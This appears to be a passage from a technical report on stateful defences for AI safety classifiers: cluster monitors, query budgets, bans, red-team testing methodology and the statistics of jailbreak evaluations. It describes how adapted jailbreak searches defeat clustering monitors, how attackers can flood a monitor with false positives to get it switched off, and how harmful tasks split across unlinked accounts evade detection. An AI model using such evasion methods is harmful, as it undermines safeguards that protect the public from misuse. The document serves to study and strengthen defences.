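Comparing a request with cluster averages takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier request. If ten million earlier requests form 10,000 clusters, the monitor makes 10,000 comparisons for each new request instead of ten million. The second model processes only a small share of the traffic, so about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

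Brown and colleagues hid simulated attacks among harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Clusters | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
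| 100 | Clusters | 66% | 1.5% |

The cluster monitor also acted sooner. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, a cluster monitor set to catch 85% of attacks refused at least one request in 4.3% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor would have had to refuse at least one request in 9% of them to catch as many attacks. But the share of harmful conversations in this test is surely far higher than in a real service, and Brown and colleagues found that the cluster monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

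They then gave six people full access to the monitor's workings and had them attack successive versions for two months. The testers made over 100,000 attempts from 1,159 user IDs. The tests showed that an attacker could spread related requests over neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to check several related clusters at once and keep only the most suspicious evidence.

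In the exercise, the monitor also detected ordinary jailbreak attempts, although it wasn't designed to. Testers tended to reuse variants of the same attack after switching accounts, so the second model received several versions together. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. A longer history within one conversation improved detection only at first.

### The November 2026 test

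An automated search for a jailbreak sends far more variants than a human tester does, so it should be easier for such a monitor to spot. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested this in November with a simpler version of Brown's monitor that ignores accumulated suspicion. Once a cluster contains five requests, a second model reads a sample of them, starting with any the ordinary classifier blocked. If the second model classifies the cluster as harmful, the monitor blocks every later request that joins it.

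The researchers used two automated attacks to try to get 35 harmful requests past the monitor, on subjects including weapons, cybercrime and hate speech. They allowed up to 250,000 queries per request for Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK AI Security Institute had announced in February, and up to 9,600 for PAIR, an older attack. The table gives the attack success rates.

| | Ordinary classifier | Cluster monitor | Cluster monitor, adapted attacks |
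|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 77% | 0% | 97–100% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% | 100% |

The original attacks failed because their queries were similar enough to fall into a few clusters, which the second model judged harmful. From then on the attacker received only blocks, which gave him no information to guide his search. With only 35 requests, the true success rate could be somewhat above 0%, but the drop from 77% is far too large to be chance.

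Attackers who knew only the monitor's general design, not its exact settings, could get around it by defeating the grouping or misleading the second model. When the attackers used a different embedding model from the defender's, attacks on the grouping still succeeded at least 89% of the time. Sabolić and colleagues also built a second monitor modelled on Clio, a system for finding patterns in how people use an AI service. This monitor groups requests by summaries as well as wording. Like the first, it cut the success rate of Boundary Point Jailbreaking to 0%, but an adapted attack raised the rate to 94%. Clustering requests by the classifier's internal representation didn't stop the adapted attack either.

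An attack counts as a success in these results whenever the classifier lets the harmful request through, even if a main model would not have given a useful answer. The classifiers were general-purpose models following instructions, and a classifier trained for the task would probably be harder to fool. The experiments cover only monitors that group requests by similarity. Even so, the results give operators good reason not to rely on clustering alone. Clustering should stop people who run a downloaded attack unchanged, at least until someone publishes an adapted version.

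Clustering's lasting advantage over budgets is that it needs no account information. Sabolić and colleagues' monitor received only a stream of requests, so an attacker gained nothing by spreading them over a thousand accounts. But rewording requests costs him almost nothing, whereas he has to pay for accounts. If an operator uses both kinds of evidence, the attacker has to vary his accounts and his wording at the same time.

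### What false positives cost

The cluster monitor blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, ten times as many as the ordinary classifier. Sabolić and colleagues measured this on public collections of real prompts, so the rates on a commercial service could differ. The table applies the measured rates to a service with 100 million requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. The first row uses the share of production traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier flagged.

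| System | Share blocked | Blocked requests per day |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier in production | 0.05% | 50,000 |
| Ordinary classifier in the November test | 0.35% | 350,000 |
| Cluster monitor in the November test | 3.5% | 3.5 million |
| The same monitor while an attacker raises its false positives | 8.7% | 8.7 million |

Suppose 10,000 of the day's requests are probes and the cluster monitor blocks all of them. It still blocks 350 harmless requests for every probe, so a block is very weak evidence that the sender is an attacker. If each block counted as a flag, someone who sent 1,000 harmless requests a month would collect 35 flags, and a limit of ten would close their account within nine days. An operator therefore shouldn't count the cluster monitor's blocks towards the same limit as blocks from an ordinary classifier.

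The last row of the table covers a different attack, in which someone tries to make the monitor block harmless users. In the November test, 250 hostile queries, 0.1% of the traffic, raised the false positive rate by 5.2 percentage points. At 100 million requests a day, 0.1% is 100,000 queries, which would cost about $50 at a twentieth of a cent each. The effect may not grow in proportion to traffic, but an attacker could plausibly cause millions of extra blocks a day for very little money. The attacker might do this to push the operator into switching the monitor off, which would let the older attacks work again.

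This is possible because the simplified monitor blocks everything that later joins a harmful cluster. Brown's original design decides on each request separately, so a harmless request in a suspicious cluster can still get through. An operator could also let cluster blocks expire, or use a cluster alarm only to apply a stricter threshold to the requests in it. If the stricter threshold blocked 5% of harmless requests, the monitor would add

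3.15% × 5% ≈ 0.16%

to the ordinary classifier's 0.35%. The service would then block about 510,000 harmless requests a day instead of 3.5 million. The real number would be higher if harmless requests in suspicious clusters tend to be borderline ones, and the looser rule would also stop fewer attacks. Nobody has published a test of this compromise against an automated search.

Human review of individual requests is too slow to correct mistakes on this scale. At two minutes per request, checking 3.5 million would take nearly 117,000 hours of work every day. Reviewing whole clusters would be much more practical, because one decision could release thousands of harmless requests.

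### Requests that nothing links

Some attacks may leave neither shared accounts nor suspicious wording for a monitor to find. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied harmful tasks that an attacker splits into permissible parts and sends from accounts the operator can't connect. They proved that no monitor can solve this problem from the requests alone.

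The proof compares two situations. In one, a single person owns three accounts, requests a different piece of code through each, and combines the answers into a hacking tool. In the other, the accounts belong to three strangers who never meet. The service receives the same words from the same accounts at the same times, so any monitor has to treat both situations alike. A better classifier or a longer memory doesn't help, because the situations differ in what happens to the answers after they leave the service.

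A monitor can still do well if honest users are recognisable. If the same established accounts keep asking for a piece of code and the attacker always uses new ones, the operator can refuse the newcomers. In the most favourable arrangement of Sun and colleagues' data, this stopped every first attempt at the price of refusing 0.8% of similar harmless requests. But attackers can try again. Call that price *d*, and suppose the operator is willing to refuse a share *β* of similar harmless requests. Then the lowest success rate she can hold an attacker to over *R* attempts is

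1 − *β* / (*d* × (*R* − (*R* − 1)*β*))

or zero if the result is negative. With *β* = 1% and *d* = 0.8%, the attacker succeeds 0% of the time with one attempt, 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, including no defence at all and a version of Brown's monitor, on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. They allowed each policy to refuse at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On unfamiliar kinds of task, attacks against every policy that stayed within these limits succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always within two. The version of Brown's monitor blocked nothing at the setting they chose for it. This test was partly unfair because the monitor's second model saw only 400 characters of a request, and a standard opening took up much of that space in the harmless examples,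 but the proof doesn't depend on this detail.

Probing a safety classifier is easier to detect than a split-up task, in which every request is one that an honest user might send. Many of the probes in a search for a jailbreak contain a harmful request or something close to it, and few honest users send long runs of those. The proof applies more directly to the borderline probes. If an attacker's questions about viruses look just like a biology student's, the operator learns nothing about who is asking by grouping them with the student's. She then needs evidence from outside the text. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable links between identities, a cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers.

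### What the operator has to keep

A monitor can detect a repeated query only if the operator keeps some record of earlier ones. Storage is cheap, since 100 million requests a day take up about 600 gigabytes if each is stored as an embedding of 1,500 four-byte numbers. The risk to privacy is a bigger problem, because people ask language models about illnesses, legal trouble and their families, and a stolen or subpoenaed record could expose them.

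Designs differ in how much user data they store. Blacklight needs only hashes, which reveal little about an image to anyone without a copy to compare. Hashes work poorly for text because rewording a sentence changes them. Embeddings change little when a request is reworded because they represent its meaning, but for the same reason someone who steals them can work out roughly what each request was about. Brown's monitor also has to store the text of suspicious requests so that the second model can read it. An operator could limit this by storing text only for requests above a certain suspicion score. If 1% of 100 million daily requests exceed it, she stores the text of one million a day.

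She also has to decide how long to keep the records. Suppose the monitor examines a cluster once it holds five requests, and an attacker who needs 660,000 queries keeps each of his clusters to at most four. The table shows how long his search would take if no other user's requests fall into those clusters.

| Records kept for | All his queries fall in one cluster | His queries fall in 1,000 clusters |
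|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 450 years | 5 months |
| 30 days | 14,000 years | 14 years |

Keeping records for a day is enough to detect an attack whose queries all look alike. A longer period helps only against attackers who can vary their queries, and the November test suggests that capable attackers can. The operator could delete most embeddings after a day and keep only those from suspicious clusters for a month. Early deletion would help attackers whose queries never raise suspicion, but it would also benefit nearly every honest user.

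A monitor that groups requests from different people may also block someone because of what strangers asked. The operator can't fully explain such a block without revealing something about the strangers' requests, and the user can't avoid another one by changing his own behaviour. If he appeals, the operator should therefore judge his request again on its own.

Some business customers don't allow the operator to keep any of their requests. She can run a separate monitor on each such customer's own systems, which would catch probing done entirely through that customer. It would miss probing that an attacker divided among several customers, unless they agreed to share embeddings or alarms with the operator.

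## Test the limits against an attacker who knows them

The cluster monitor in the November 2026 test stopped the original Boundary Point attack but not the adapted version. An operator who had tried only the original attack would have confidently released the monitor. Many other defences have failed in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

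Old attacks make a poor test because the operator has usually seen them and may have trained or tuned her defence on them. A real attacker who runs into a limit works out what stopped him and changes that part of his method. If no tester gets through, the operator learns only that those testers failed with the time and access they had. She therefore has to state who they were, how long they had and what access they were given.

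### Describe the attacker first

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. To test query limits, the operator has to specify the first step in numbers. The table describes two possible attackers.

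| | Lone novice | Expert group |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Public documentation and published attacks | Full design of every limit, except secret keys |
| Accounts | 20 | 5,000 |
| Money | $30,000 | $500,000 |
| Time | Three months | One year |
| Bans | Active | Active |

The novice's $30,000 comes from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than that amount of money. The other figures are only examples.

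Testers rarely put in as much effort as a determined attacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests compensating by telling testers exactly how the safeguards work, or by loosening the thresholds. It also says testers should be separate from the people who build the safeguards, who may overlook their own mistakes. Clymer and colleagues say testers should also earn large bonuses for getting past the safeguards and own no shares in the company, since a shareholder gains if the model passes.

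Giving testers more access than an attacker would have makes their results harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government testers received classifier scores, design documents and versions of the model with and without safeguards. Such access helps testers find weaknesses quickly, but the number of queries they need doesn't show how many an attacker who sees only the classifier's labels would need. An operator can solve this by testing in two phases. The testers begin with full access, then use what they learned to attack again through ordinary accounts while the operator counts their queries.

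### Exempt accounts test only the classifier

If the operator exempts an account from bans, the tester can keep searching for a way past the classifier however often it blocks him. The test then measures only the classifier, and doesn't show whether the deployed system would have closed his accounts before he succeeded.

The UK AI Security Institute used exempt accounts for both its February 2026 attack and its 2025 tests of OpenAI's biology safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that by the end of those tests, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered a large number of flags. OpenAI concludes that a real attacker would probably have lost his account. That is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of flags, so outsiders can't work out how many accounts he would have needed.

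Leaving bans on throughout a test causes other problems. Testers spend their time opening accounts instead of attacking, and the results become more erratic. Clymer and colleagues therefore measure bans separately. In the main test, the system tells a tester when it would have banned him and adds a penalty to his recorded time. A second team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of methods that testers can't legally use. The attacker's total is then

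total time = time spent searching + bans × time to replace an account

If a tester searches for 100 hours and would have lost 40 accounts, each taking three hours to replace, the formula gives a total of 220 hours. It assumes that every account is equally hard to replace, but the fortieth may be much harder than the first because the operator has 39 others to link it to. The operator should also run a few complete searches with bans, budgets and the metadetector switched on, using accounts that the testers obtained as an attacker would. If these searches take much more or less time than the formula predicts, the operator should use the measured times instead.

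### What to record

| Record | Easy to overlook |
|---|---|
| Queries and flags before the first evasion | Searches that never succeeded |
| Accounts and days used | Accounts that the operator closed before they were any use |
| Whether the evasion is universal | It has to work on harmful requests the tester hadn't seen |
| Quality of the answers | How the same model answers without safeguards |
| Time until a working fix | The clock starts at the first success, not the first report |
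| Harmless requests blocked | Requests that failed because the operator closed a harmless account |
| Added delay | The slowest 1% of answers as well as the typical one |
| Running cost | Human reviewers and appeals |

An attacker may get past the classifier once long before finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the four people who got answers to all eight questions in the February 2025 demonstration each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. After they had seven answers, the last one took at least three more hours. Clymer and colleagues therefore plot the number of harmful requests each tester has gotten fulfilled against the time spent. If the line rises steeply after the first success, the tester has probably found a universal jailbreak. If it rises slowly, the tester has had to start almost from scratch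 with each question.

The successful answers in the demonstration scored 4.8 for detail on average, compared with 7.0 for an unguarded model. But participants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, so they might have extracted more if they had kept going.

The operator has to measure how often the classifier blocks harmless requests on the same version that the testers attack. Otherwise she could report the attack results of a strict classifier alongside the false positive rate of a lenient one. Anthropic acknowledges that its deployed classifiers were smaller than those in the demonstration and had a lower target for false positives, so the deployed ones might be easier to evade. Anthropic later chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5's hacking classifiers than it had for earlier models, accepting more false positives.

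Measuring a low false positive rate takes many harmless requests. If the rate is 0.05%, a test of 1,000 harmless requests would produce no blocks 61% of the time. Estimating the rate to within about 20% takes around 100 blocks, and therefore around 200,000 harmless requests.

### When nobody gets through

Suppose testers make 35 independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^35. The highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

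(1 − *p*)^35 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/35) ≈ 8.2%

An attacker with an 8.2% success rate per attempt has a better than even chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. For larger tests, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest true success rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

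Attempts are often not independent, because one program attacking similar requests tends to succeed or fail on all of them. If the 35 requests cover seven subjects, and all requests on a subject have the same outcome, the test contains only seven independent attempts and the upper limit is 35%.

The same reasoning applies to hours of testing. Cunningham and colleagues' testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of work on the production system, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about one every 580 hours. This assumes that every hour has the same chance of success, which is doubtful because testers build on what they learned in earlier hours.

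More importantly, this upper limit on the success rate applies only to the attack that the testers used. In November, the unmodified attack failed all 35 times, which implies a success rate below about 8%, but the adapted version succeeded at least 97% of the time. Repeating the original attack 3,000 times would not have revealed that weakness. An operator with money for more testing should usually hire a different kind of attacker before running more repeats.

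### How long an evasion lasts

In its 2025 report, Anthropic estimated that it could often fix a vulnerability in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, but that more fundamental vulnerabilities could take weeks or months. Producing a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though putting it into production could add days. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days.

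Whether that holds depends on how often new ones appear. If they don't overlap,

share of time exposed = repair time / time between new jailbreaks

If a new jailbreak appears every 30 days and each takes five days to fix, the system is exposed for one day in six. A jailbreak that takes two months to fix leaves the system exposed for that whole time, so the slowest repairs matter more than the typical one. Slow repairs do happen. Anthropic patched some of the vulnerabilities that government testers found, but one led it to restructure its safeguards.

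Anthropic's estimate covers public jailbreaks. A private one lasts until somebody notices it, and the operator can measure how long that takes by running a test without telling her monitoring staff. She knows when her testers succeeded, so she can count the days until the staff react.

The operator also needs to test each fix. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from an earlier test by date and trained a classifier on variations of the older half. The attack success rate on the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. However, the people who wrote the newer prompts had never faced the retrained classifier, so they hadn't tried to get around it. The fix also raised the share of blocked questions in a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. So when the operator reruns the search after a fix, she should also recount how many harmless queries the classifier blocks.

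### What published tests count

| | Cost of the search | Bans | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's tests for OpenAI | A "large number" of flags | Disabled | Repeated fixes during testing, without times |
| Anthropic's demonstration and report | Hours per person | None during the demonstration | 1–10 days, or weeks to months |
| Clymer and colleagues' example | Hours, with penalties for bans | Separate test | One month to bring the risk back down |

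OpenAI also reports fixing two vulnerabilities within one business day after the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found them. But the vulnerabilities let attackers take over sessions of its ChatGPT Agent product, so the one-day fix doesn't show how quickly OpenAI can repair a safety classifier.

Government evaluators often report how much expert time an attack takes. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Hours measure skilled labour well but are a poor measure of automated searches. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports dollars instead. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and broke two of them for under $300 each, but failed to break the others. A dollar figure makes models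 easier to compare, but the operator also needs to know how many times the attack was flagged to work out how much a ban would add to its cost.

AI companies offer bounties for finding evasions. Anthropic's 2025 programme paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or $520 an hour for someone who takes 50 hours to find one. In July 2026, OpenAI raised its reward for universal biology jailbreaks from $25,000 to $50,000 and made the programme permanent and private (OpenAI, 2026). If nobody claims such a reward, finding a jailbreak may cost more than the reward pays, or the programme's terms may have kept capable people away. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that researchers have to be accepted into the programmes and sign broad confidentiality agreements, and that companies grade the reports by criteria they don't publish.

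The rules of a bounty also determine what it measures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required one prompt that gets all five test questions answered from a clean chat without triggering moderation. That is a demanding standard for the finished prompt, but it doesn't penalize participants for the flags they collect while looking for it.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating hacking jailbreaks similarly has no separate score for queries, flags or bans. It adds up scores for how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to obtain. A technique that takes months of specialist work scores zero for ease of obtaining it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to grade reports and publish how long each model's developer takes to fix them. Operators could then compare their own repair times with other companies'.

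A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Clymer and colleagues' example turns the cost of evading safeguards into an estimate of risk. Suppose someone needs *r* answers from the model and can use *Q* a day. With an unguarded model this takes *r*/*Q* days. Safeguards add *E*(*r*) days of searching for evasions, so he reaches the same chance of success later:

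*p*guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

If the attacker needs 60 answers and can use two a day, he needs 30 days with an unguarded model. If the safeguards add 45 days, he needs 75. Suppose half of all such attackers would persist for 30 days but only a fifth would persist for 75. The safeguards then cut the number who get all 60 answers by 60%. A universal jailbreak undoes much of this reduction, because *E*(*r*) hardly grows once the attacker has one.

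Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Their one-month limit for repairs also depends on a novice needing months to carry out the harm. In their example simulation, the risk stayed below the acceptable level for three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. They leave open what to do about harms that someone could cause within days.

### An experiment on watermark defences

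The tests of watermark countermeasures used different detectors, attackers and rates of blocking harmless queries, so their results don't show which countermeasures would protect a safety classifier. Researchers could compare them directly by training one classifier, freezing its weights and attacking it while different countermeasures are switched on. The classifier could block a harmless subject, such as detailed advice on beekeeping, so that the researchers could publish every attack safely. Questions about gardening could serve as the borderline cases.

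| Countermeasure | Switched off | Switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only answers | The user sees the classifier's score | The user sees only whether it blocked the input |
| Keyed randomness | Fixed threshold | A secret function of the input lowers the threshold by varying amounts |
| Budget | No limit | The account closes after ten flags; the count falls by one a month |
| Metadetector | Each request judged alone | Stricter threshold for suspicious clusters of requests from all accounts |

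Turning each of the four countermeasures on or off gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, or arms. Every arm must block the same share of harmless requests, say 0.5%, because otherwise a countermeasure could look effective just by blocking more of everything. That share includes requests that fail because the system has closed a harmless user's account. If the metadetector adds 0.2%, the researchers raise the classifier's own threshold until it blocks only 0.3%. The higher threshold will let some harmful requests through on the first try, so the researchers should also record what share gets through.

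The researchers test each arm against an unmodified published attack, an attack by a team that knows everything except the secret keys, and an attack prepared on a surrogate. The attackers get $10,000, up to 1,000 accounts and 30 days. The main result is how much they spend on queries and accounts before they find a universal evasion. If they don't find one, the researchers record the cost as "more than $10,000". Teams should attack the arms in random order, because what they learn on one will help with the next.

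Suppose the cost of a search typically varies by a factor of three either way. An experiment would then need about 40 searches with a countermeasure and 40 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the countermeasure doubles the cost. Five searches in each of the 16 arms are enough, because each countermeasure is on in half of the 80 searches. At 660,000 queries per search, the queries would cost about $26,000 for each type of attack. The same searches would also show, less precisely, whether a budget and a metadetector work better together than their separate effects suggest.

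To find out whether the countermeasures carry over, the researchers repeat the experiment with a watermark detector, again keeping the burden on honest users equal. For each countermeasure they calculate

ratio = median cost with it / median cost without it

and compare the ratio for the watermark with the ratio for the classifier.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Ratio of at least 10 for both, against attackers who adapt | The countermeasure carries over |
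| At least 10 for the watermark, close to 1 for the classifier | It doesn't carry over |
| Only the unmodified attack gets more expensive | It stops people who run downloaded software, until someone updates the software |
| Direct searches get more expensive, but attacks prepared on a surrogate don't | Attackers will switch to surrogates |
| All four together do no better than the best one alone | The other three aren't worth their cost |
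| More harmful requests pass on the first try | The countermeasure may do more harm than good, even if searches get more expensive |

The researchers should choose the tenfold mark and the method of analysis before the first search. If they compare 15 arms with the undefended one at the usual 5% significance level, at least one would look better by luck about half the time, even if none of the countermeasures worked.
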